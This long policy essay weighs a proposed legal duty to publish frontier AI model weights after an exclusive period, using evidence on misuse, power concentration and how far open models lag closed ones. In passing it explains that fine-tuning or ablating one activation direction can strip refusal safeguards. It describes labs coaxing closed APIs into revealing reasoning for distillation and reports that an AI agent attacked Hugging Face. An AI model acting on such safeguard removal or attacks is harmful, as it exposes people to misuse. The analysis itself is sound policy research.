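# Mandatory delayed release of AI model weights: exclusivity, power concentration and misuse risk

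## What is mandatory delayed release, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Mandatory delayed release is a proposed rule for companies that build the most capable AI models. A company could keep a new model to itself for a limited time, called the exclusive period, and would then have to publish the model's weights so that anyone could download them. The rule is a compromise between letting a few firms control the best models for as long as they like and releasing every new model on its first day to everyone, including people who would use it to do harm. No country appears to have such a law, though some developers publish weaker models by choice and a few writers have proposed parts of the rule.

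### Weights, open and closed

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers many times over, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights little by little until the output is good, which takes an enormous amount of computing. The software that does the arithmetic afterwards is ordinary by comparison, so anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

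The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access through a chat window or an API, which lets other programs send requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialized hardware while others run on a personal device, and that most of the capable ones are now Chinese.

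Open weights give users less than open source does. According to Lawfare, a user with only the weights can run a model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular job. Retraining the model from scratch requires the original training data. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to the terms "open" and "closed" because an AI system has many components, and a developer can share some and withhold others. The weights still matter most for a release law because they let outsiders use and change the model without anyone's permission.

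### Why nobody can take publication back

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, "Open-weight AI models come with no undo button." People copy the file to private machines and share it, and deleting the original doesn't remove those copies. The developer also can't see how people use a downloaded model, because it runs on their own hardware. With a closed model, the developer can log and filter requests and suspend accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the loss of recall and monitoring among the distinguishing properties of downloadable models.

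Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this behavior depends on weights that users can change once they have them. A user can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* summarizes research showing that refusals can be even easier to remove: deleting a single direction in the model's internal activity is enough, and safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines, which itself publishes open-weight models, concludes that developers cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard. Özcan and colleagues report that users can also weaken refusals by accident while fine-tuning. Licenses do not reliably prevent misuse either. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

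A developer that releases weights must therefore judge the model against tools that do not exist yet. Marks (2023), in *Thoughts on open source AI*, imagines an open model that is harmless when combined with today's best closed system but dangerous when combined with that system's successor, released a few months later. This is a reason to err toward waiting, since a government can shorten a delay that proves too long but cannot recall weights once they are released. The reason is not decisive, because a firm that uses the delay to entrench itself may also be hard to dislodge.

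### Two fears

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned early on that if weights stay closed, people with the full version of a powerful model will have far more power than people who can only use it through a restricted service. The holder can run as many copies as its hardware allows, switch off the refusals, retrain the model for any purpose and decide who else may use it, while customers can do only what the current terms of service permit. While AI is just a convenience, this is a familiar complaint about dominant suppliers. But if AI comes to do much of the economy's work, science and military planning, a few firms, or the officials able to command them, would hold power that nobody else could check.

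AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this prospect "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate but "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) accepts that advanced systems could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that safety has become the reason for letting a few private companies decide who works with the most capable ("frontier") models. The worst case may involve models that the public cannot even rent. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns of a large gap between what a company uses internally and what it sells, with only the leading company and some senior officials aware of how fast AI is advancing.

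If the developer publishes the weights, the fear is proliferation, in which a dangerous capability spreads to many actors whom nobody can monitor or force to give it up. In April 2026, as Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Anthropic could give that model to a small group of trusted organizations first. If it had published the weights, criminal groups would have had the model on the same day. Millions of people could download published weights, and the damage depends on the worst of those users, not the average one.

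Biological attacks may be harder still to defend against. Ngo (2024), in *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, expects attack to outpace defense in the long run, because people can harden infrastructure but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now. He worries more about a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions than about a lone terrorist.

Experience so far provides little evidence either way. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and in August 2025 AI Frontiers argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Both judgments predate the Mythos Preview results.

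Withholding model weights to prevent misuse adds to fears of concentrated power, and publishing them to spread power adds to fears of misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers of open-weight models lose the ability to revoke access or update safeguards, while supporters see this as the models' strength because no single company controls who uses them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the choice formally, finds that publication narrows the capability gap between rich and poor actors but raises the total capability in circulation. A government that wants to narrow the gap this way therefore has to accept the increase in total capability.

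Closing the weights does not fully reverse this. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the file, buy access through an intermediary, use a comparable foreign model, or train a copy on the closed model's answers ("distillation"). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls this asymmetric proliferation. Withholding can still slow some attackers, but it most reliably holds back those with the fewest alternatives, including universities and small firms. Safety regulation can also favor closed developers. AI Frontiers points out that a developer with custody of its model can comply with licensing and liability rules far more easily than one that has released the weights, and critics such as the Trump administration adviser David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture.

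How much harm a given model can do depends on what defenders have when it is released, so a delay may reduce the risk. Marks uses an extreme example, asking whether releasing the weights of GPT-5 would be a catastrophic risk in 2100, when people are colonizing Mars with the help of a trustworthy superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the same reasoning to a much shorter gap, arguing that if the closed models are trustworthy, a lead of about six months gives them time to warn of what is coming and help prepare for it.

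A legislator who adopts the rule is betting that an older model is still useful to outsiders but no longer helps attackers much. The same capability can serve both groups, since a model that is good at finding software flaws helps people fix them and helps people exploit them. The rule therefore works only if the danger declines faster than the usefulness as the model ages.

### The parts of the rule

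A law requiring delayed release would first have to specify which models it covers, most likely by a threshold of training computation, perhaps combined with company size. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a US bill that would place transparency duties on developers that train models with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A release law could use the same thresholds. It is harder to decide whether the law should cover models that a company uses but never sells. Gold (2026), who argues in *An open letter to Dario* for publication on launch day rather than after a delay, would exempt them. Under that exemption, a firm could keep its best model to itself indefinitely by never offering it to the public.

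The drafter must also choose which event starts the delay period. A public launch is easy to prove, but a developer could use the model privately for a year before launch and so get two years of exclusivity under a one-year rule. Counting from the end of training would prevent this, but the end date would be open to dispute because developers keep adjusting their models after launch. These adjustments also mean that the law must specify which version of the model the developer has to release.

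At a minimum, the developer must release the weights, whatever code others need to run them, and a license that allows others to do so. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) give the fullest list in *Position*, a proposal about much smaller models. They ask for the weights, a document on the model's design and intended use, a general description of the training data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation, all under a permissive license.

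The power to order a safety hold may matter more than the length of the exclusive period, even if the length draws more debate. A hold postpones a scheduled release because of a specified danger, and the law must say who can order one, on what evidence and for how long. If the developer can order its own hold, or if a regulator's hold has no expiry date, the exclusive period could last indefinitely.

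Take an imaginary model, A, under a 12-month period that starts at public launch:

- October 1, 2027: the developer finishes training A and begins to use it internally. The clock has not started.
- January 1, 2028: the developer launches A as a paid service, and the clock starts. Selected defenders, such as makers of operating systems, get deeper access so that they can find and fix weaknesses before the weights are out.
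- July 1, 2028: the developer launches a better model, B, which gets a 12-month clock of its own.
- October 1, 2028: the regulator's last day to order a safety hold on A, with reasons and a new date.
- January 1, 2029: with no hold in force, the developer publishes A's weights. B stays closed until July.

Outsiders get model A fifteen months after its developer started using it and six months after a better model went on sale. Defenders get access earlier, during what is called a defender-first window. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, this gives them a real head start only if they deploy their protections before publication and before attackers find a substitute, meaning another model or tool with the same relevant capability.

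### Three versions, and a staged launch

The timeline for A follows the fixed-term version. Everyone knows the release date in advance, so defenders can plan for it, but it arrives whether or not they have finished.

A successor rule would make the developer publish A when B launches, on July 1, 2028, six months earlier. The developer would always keep its best model closed and publish the previous one. Some companies already do something loosely similar by choice. OpenAI published its open-weight GPT-OSS two days before launching the stronger, closed GPT-5, and AI Frontiers described an "unspoken consensus" forming around that pattern, although GPT-OSS was a separate model, not a retired flagship. If the successor rule were law, a developer could postpone publishing A by keeping B in-house or calling it an update. The delay would also shrink when progress speeds up and successors come sooner,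 which is when defenders have the most to adapt to.

Under a safety-condition rule, publication waits until society can withstand the model. Marks worked out this version in the most detail, for developers who want to publish. He adapts a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the affected parties privately, gives them time to fix it and then goes public. Google allowed 90 days when it broke the SHA-1 hash function, a tool for checking that data is genuine. For an AI model, evaluators fine-tune it and give it outside tools to learn what new harms it makes possible. They disclose these harms to the relevant bodies, which build defenses such as a free and reliable detector for the model's phishing messages or compulsory screening of DNA orders. The developer may publish only once the defenses are in place, even if that takes ten years.

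Marks only about half endorsed his own plan, mainly because he doubted that evaluators could foresee every harm. He conceded that if dangerous models arrive before the defenses do, the plan amounts to a ban "with extra steps". A commenter predicted that it would become a ban in any case, since nobody can show that a model enables no new harm and few people have much incentive to certify one as safe. Marks replied that the rule would apply only to foundation models, perhaps those above some threshold of training computation. That would reduce the number of evaluations but not solve the incentive problem. Ngo, who credits Marks with the idea, preferred a fixed delay because he expected red tape and special interests to bog down an open-ended process.

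When written as mandates, all three versions end in a duty to publish the weights, but a staged launch does not. In the staged launch Thinking Machines describes, a limited group first gets access through an API. Then the public gets monitored access, vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted researchers examine its internals. Open weights may follow, but the company says the stages are "not a fixed sequence that automatically ends with releasing the model's weights". The developer decides at every step whether the evidence is good enough, so a staged launch may handle misuse well and still leave power with the developer.

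### Who has proposed it

Mandatory delayed release is a legal duty to publish the full weights of a closed frontier model after a set period. Few people have proposed it, and no published text appears to contain the whole rule, though some contain half of it.

One half of mandatory delayed release is the wait before publication. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from 2023, argued that developers should not open some highly capable models, "at least not initially". Marks published his plan on November 3 of that year. On July 31, 2024, Ngo wrote that if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones, he would "favor mandating a 'responsible disclosure' period" before release. The same month, the NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some future weights. These proposals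 concern developers who want to publish and would not make a closed company open its models. Ngo thought a lag of a year or two was ideal and saw no need to act in 2024 because that lag already existed. By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, according to Hedlin, so Ngo's condition for a mandate now looks much closer to being met.

The other half is the duty to publish, and the closest proposal comes from Upadhyay and colleagues. In October 2025 they proposed that any laboratory releasing a frontier model be required to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months of deployment. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (weights) as the original, and regulators could fine a laboratory that failed to comply or suspend its future releases. They estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters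 would cost only $92,759. Its purpose is safety research, on the theory that methods which work on the small model carry over to the large one. They design the analog so that it cannot replace the original commercially, which protects the developer's business but also means that publishing it would shift very little power away from the developer.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made a related but broader proposal. *Cryptonewz's Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports that his essay "Balance of Power" proposes mandatory diffusion of technology as a counterweight to both governments and corporations. Mandatory delayed release would combine the fixed waiting period from Ngo with the compulsion from Upadhyay and colleagues, and apply both to the real model.

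### How to judge it

Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much power it spreads and how much misuse it adds, compared with what would happen without it. On the misuse side, absolute uplift is the help a model gives someone bent on harm compared with having no such model, and marginal uplift is the help it gives beyond the substitutes already available. Thinking Machines measured marginal uplift when it released its Inkling models. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, tested them on biological, chemical and cyber tasks, and found no new uplift over open-weight models that people could already download. The company rightly called such a finding important but not sufficient, since many releases that each add almost no uplift can together add a significant amount.

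The same discount applies to the mandate's effect on concentrated power, though advocates of openness are less inclined to make it. If another developer publishes a model comparable to A seven months after A's launch, a law that forces A's release at twelve months gives the public a second model of a kind it has already had for five months. The second model may still be useful, for instance to a buyer who does not want to depend on a Chinese developer. The discount shrinks if developers publish fewer models voluntarily. Meta, long the leading American champion of open models, has delayed its largest one and suggested that it may keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. If others do the same, a mandate would make far more capability available than the public would otherwise get, both to the people it is meant to help and to those the delay is meant to hold back.

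## How quickly do open models catch up without a mandate?

Without a law requiring release, open-weight models have matched closed models roughly three to eight months after the closed models launched. This lag is the baseline for judging a mandate.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average lag for the year so far at four months. The difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

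Epoch's four-month figure is an average over each day in the period. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and looks back for the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch recalculates them on many random resamplings of the benchmark results. It treats the open model as having caught up if it wins in at least 5% of the resamplings, which is a generous threshold. When Epoch instead requires the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag for the same models and data grows from four months to six.

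Raschka (2026) made the newest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index, compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a better open model, so a figure taken on release day understates the typical lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was published on December 1.

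Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets a similar result by comparing the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models have doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so this gap of 0.8 doublings is a lag of about 4.4 months.

The most detailed figures on hacking skill come from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did as well as closed models launched four months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got only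 as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives less weight to the network result because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls partway through one lacks the hacking skill for that step or the ability to follow a long plan.

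In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

### Why the figures disagree

Estimates of the lag differ largely because developers could see some of the tests and not others. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a lag of about eight months on its own set of benchmarks, which it had fixed in advance and which included non-public tests.

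CAISI's method borrows from school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when American models had the Chinese model's current ability. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, launched the same month, scored 1260. This gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

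A comparison across 17 benchmarks also found a longer lag on private tests, roughly 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 on public ones. Open developers may train harder toward public tests, or fail to filter the questions out of their training data. Epoch AI says its own estimate of four months may be too low, partly because open models do worse on private benchmarks. A user's new problem is much like a private test, so the general lag in practice is probably nearer to six or eight months than to three. The lag also varies by type of task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched a closed model from December on overall ability and one from February on cyber.

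The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of partly built IKEA furniture. The gap can also vary widely between measures of the same model. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at release, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a large gap on attacks against the software inside the Chrome browser. The strongest closed models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. It did finish the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts.

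All these methods compare today's best open model with the older closed model it matches, so they can't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months doesn't predict how soon open models will match those jumps.

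Forecasts from the trend have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended the line on one popular index until the gap reached zero, which gave the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He didn't believe the forecast himself, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found the 93-day gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes cycles in which a closed lab makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models take half as long in each era as in the one before to match the closed model that began it. This measures how fast a breakthrough spreads, but closed labs may have launched several better models by the time open developers catch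 up with that first one.

Published lags are also measured from when outsiders can use the closed model, so they leave out the months the developer may have used it internally. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and some models never go on sale. If a company uses a model for three months before launching it, and an open equivalent arrives four months after launch, the company's staff were ahead of the public for seven months. Published figures therefore understate how far the public is behind the people inside the leading companies. They are still the right figures to compare with an exclusive period that starts at launch, since both are measured from the same day.

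### Where the substitutes come from

Most open-weight substitutes come from companies that train their own models. Matching an existing model takes fewer resources than developing the first one, because the follower knows that a method works and can skip approaches that failed. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative, is eleven times as large. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0.

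A follower can also use distillation, training its own model to imitate another model's outputs. According to Lambert's *Open models recap*, Chinese laboratories trick closed models' APIs into revealing the models' step-by-step reasoning and their commands to software tools. Imitating these records gives a laboratory's own model a start in a skill such as programming. The laboratory then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of problems and the training strengthens whatever worked.

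How much distillation contributes is disputed. Lambert thinks it matters less than it used to, because the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning. A big run can involve tens of millions of attempts, and having a closed model grade them all would be extremely expensive and slow. He adds that researchers who tried to improve a model by imitating a stronger teacher have often failed, for reasons nobody understands. He credits distillation with a few months' gain in a particular field. Cloutier and colleagues give it more weight, citing it as one reason no method stays secret. If Lambert is right, blocking distillation completely would increase the lag only a little. Publishing a closed model's weights would help imitators much more, since they could then generate as many records as they liked and study the model's design.

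Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself with no lag, perhaps before its launch, and leaderboards won't show the theft. We therefore can't infer from a low published lag which models a capable intelligence service has.

The lag also depends on hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. That lag is more relevant for people without access to a data center, who can't run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, needs a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load. But renting is getting cheap. At the developers' own prices, one long run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was worse at the attack, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for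 the price of one run with Claude Opus 4.5.

Chips for training are harder to get in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Lambert believes Chinese laboratories have obtained many more chips despite US export restrictions, partly by using data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Chinese chips are also improving, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained its latest LongCat model entirely on them.

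### What could lengthen the lag

The best open models come from a handful of companies, and any of them can stop publishing weights. Meta's Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, was available only through Meta's own service. Epoch AI scores it at 155.1, roughly level with a closed model launched two months earlier. That is more than three points above Kimi K2.6, a strong open model that Moonshot published twelve days after Muse Spark. Releasing Muse Spark's weights would have considerably shortened the lag between open and closed models that spring. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open ones, also offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

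A company can partly close its models through its licenses. Lambert's guest, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, said that the Chinese developer MiniMax had made its licenses increasingly restrictive. But Tencent dropped terms that had barred anyone in the EU, Britain or South Korea from using its models. Restrictive licenses would lengthen the lag mainly for law-abiding companies.

Governments could restrict open models too. In July 2026 Lambert said the US government was looking for ways to limit the use of the best Chinese open-weight models, perhaps through vague legal threats rather than an explicit ban. By September, according to Mozilla, it had debated a ban and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't yet cover open ones.

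Closed developers might also extend their lead. Brand expects them to restrict their best models to a few users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while models slightly behind the frontier become a cheap commodity. Rivals would then have less to study and imitate. Rising training costs could also widen the gap, though Lambert had expected them to do so already and says the opposite happened.

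For now, most of the news suggests that companies will publish more models. China's president, Xi Jinping, committed to open source as a strategy in July 2026. Alibaba then said that its next large Qwen model would be open, and Amazon has published Ergo. But Xi could change his mind, which would matter because most of the strongest open models come from companies subject to his government.

### What a mandate would have added

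Epoch's scores from May 2026 let us test a release law as if it had already applied to OpenAI's o3, launched on April 16, 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, launched on November 18, 2025. The table compares each model on its release date with a strong open-weight model that was already available. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Closed model | Exclusive period | Release due | ECI score | Open model already available | ECI score |
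|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6 months | October 16, 2025 | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
| o3 | 12 months | April 16, 2026 | 147.3 (144.2–154.3) | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 months | May 18, 2026 | 153.5 (150.8–161.4) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 (148.4–159.3) |

If o3's weights had been released after six months, o3 would have scored slightly higher than the open model at that point. After twelve months, it would have scored slightly lower. Four days after the twelve-month date, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, more than four points above o3. With a six-month delay, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored higher than Kimi K2.6 when its weights were released.

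All of these intervals overlap, including those of o3 and Kimi K2.6, so we can't tell from the data which model in any pair was better. If the mandated delay is close to the time open models already take to catch up, a mandated release adds a point or two on an index where the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points.

The result is much clearer with a longer delay. A twelve-month rule would have required Google to publish Gemini 3 Pro's weights on November 18, 2026, two weeks after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1, which has an ECI score of 166 according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If the two models also match on Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro's weights would have come out when an open model already scored more than 12 points higher.

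### The dilemma

If the exclusive period is longer than the time open models take to catch up, attackers and everyone else will already have something as good when the weights are released, so the release adds little danger and little access. If the period is shorter, the release gives both groups a capability they lacked. As long as both groups have the same substitutes, a legislator can't choose a period that widens access without also helping attackers.

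The wait for an open model depends on which models a user can adopt. A bank or government agency that can't use Chinese models has to wait for the American ones, which on Raschka's figures were about six months behind in early December. An attacker can use Kimi, a Chinese model, and wait three months. An exclusive period of four or five months would fall between the two, so a mandated American release would help the bank more than the attacker.

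Unfortunately, a mandate adds most where open models are furthest behind, and on these figures cyber is one of those areas. The best open-weight model from any country was six to seven months behind on cyber in October, so a five-month rule would have given attackers something new. The same rule would have added little to general ability, where Epoch's average lag is four months. The developer can't easily release the general ability at five months and the hacking ability at nine, because both are in the same weights. A cautious legislator would therefore set the period by the most dangerous capability and accept that open models will already have matched much of the rest by the time the weights are released.

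### Is the rule worth having as insurance?

A supporter of the mandate can accept all this and still want the law, because today's short lag depends on voluntary decisions by a few companies, most of them in one country. If those companies stop publishing weights, a mandate would cap the lag on launched models at the length of the exclusive period. While they continue, it would mostly force the release of models that open ones have already matched, so it should do fairly little harm. The law would also be much easier to pass now than after a few firms had become powerful enough to block it.

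This is a good argument for having some law ready, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. Such a law is useful only when substitutes are scarce, which is also when a release helps attackers most. Suppose Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all closed their models and the lag grew to two years. A twelve-month mandate would then give the public a model a year ahead of anything else it could download, and criminals would get it on the same day. The model's age alone would not justify releasing it. A supporter would have to show that defenders had used the twelve months well, or that the concentration of power had become the worse danger.

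The argument for a mandate is strongest if open models fall further behind because the United States restricts Chinese ones. Attackers abroad could keep using the Chinese models after law-abiding companies had lost them. Lambert makes this point against a ban, and Brand gives an example. When an AI agent attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the company from using them to analyze the attack, so it used the Chinese model GLM. Under a ban, a mandated American release would give defenders a replacement for what they had lost, and would add less to what attackers already had. But a government worried enough about open weights to ban Chinese models may not want to force American companies to publish theirs.

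Legislators could also write a standby law that takes effect only if the lag passes a set limit. This would avoid pointless releases while open developers are keeping up, but whether the law took effect would depend on how the lag was measured. In May 2026, a six-month limit would have been exceeded by CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not by Epoch's four-month average. Companies that would have to publish their weights would have an incentive to argue for Epoch's method, so legislators would have to specify the test, and the rule for declaring a tie, before anyone knew the result.

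## Would publishing older models reduce the concentration of power?

Publishing older models would probably weaken AI companies' hold on customers who don't need the best model. It would do much less to reduce the power that comes from having a better model than everyone else and more chips to run it on. Both effects would be small as long as developers who publish their weights voluntarily keep up, so the rule would matter mainly if they fell behind.

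### Prices

A seller has market power when it can charge far more than its costs without losing customers. Suppose a law firm values a contract review by the newest closed model at $100 and one by last year's model at $70. If a single company controls both models, it can charge close to $100. If last year's weights are public, any cloud company can run them, and competition pushes the price of a review toward the cost of running the model, say $5. The old model now leaves the law firm $65 better off, so the firm will pay at most $35 for the new one. In general:

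highest price for the new model = (value of the new model − value of the old model) + cost of running the old model

Once an older model's weights are public, the developer can charge only for what its newer model adds. This limits the price tightly when the two models are similar, but not at all for work that the older model can't do.

Competition between closed developers also keeps prices down, so the rule would matter most if that competition weakened. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would readily pay ten times today's prices. He worries that a few companies could raise prices that much if they faced no open-weight competition.

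Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats free models as ordinary competition. It argues that they pose little threat to frontier models as long as customers keep paying for the frontier models, and that if customers switch, the extra ability wasn't worth the price. But this argument concerns companies that choose to publish their models. Under a mandate, a developer would have to compete with its own earlier model, which it paid to train.

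Publishing older models would most clearly benefit companies that build products on top of models. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of the agency's 2024 report, notes that a dominant developer can cut off API access to a start-up that becomes a competitive threat. A start-up running its own copy doesn't face that risk. NTIA expected open weights to make these downstream markets more competitive but to have little effect on competition to build the best models, because few organizations have enough computing power to take part. Open models have since come within months of the frontier, but mostly because companies with large budgets trained their own, and downloading an old model doesn't provide such a budget.

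### Dependence on one supplier

A customer can be in a weak position even when prices are low. The developer can change the model, restrict its use or end the service, and a hospital that has built its record-keeping around the model has to accept this or rebuild. Konwinski gives an example from 2026, when Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen answers for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects more to the company's assumption that it had the right to make this decision than to the decision itself.

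If the weights are published, the hospital can move to another host or to its own servers and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Nobody can withdraw the model, including its developer and the developer's government. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property. The hospital benefits even if it doesn't switch, because a supplier that knows a customer can leave has to offer better terms.

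During the exclusive period, a customer that relies on the newest model can only fall back on an older one, and may lose functions that the older one can't perform. It also needs engineers and hardware to run the older model. A ministry in a country with few data centers might run the published model on an American company's cloud, and would then still depend on an American company and on US export rules. But it's usually easier to change cloud companies than to replace a model that only one company has.

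### Chips, users and staff

Releasing the weights gives everyone the same file, but how much work someone can do with it depends on how many chips they have. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

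The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from about 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years.

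Suppose OpenAI had to publish an old model and a university with 500 H100s downloaded it. OpenAI would still have about 3,500 times as much computing capacity. If both used all their capacity to run that model, OpenAI could run thousands of copies for each one at the university. This difference matters a great deal if power comes from the total amount of work that AI does for its owner, though it hardly matters to a person who wants help with a grant application.

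Much of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading laboratories, which strengthens the case for the rule. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI capacity at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. The five leading developers together probably used less than half, although their share may grow. Other companies could run published models on the rest, but they would have to rent much of it from the same five owners.

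Companies with far fewer chips have still been able to follow the leading AI developers closely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. (Another Epoch estimate puts China's share since 2022 at about 10%.) Chinese companies nevertheless make the best open models. But even following the leaders takes many more chips than a typical university or ministry has.

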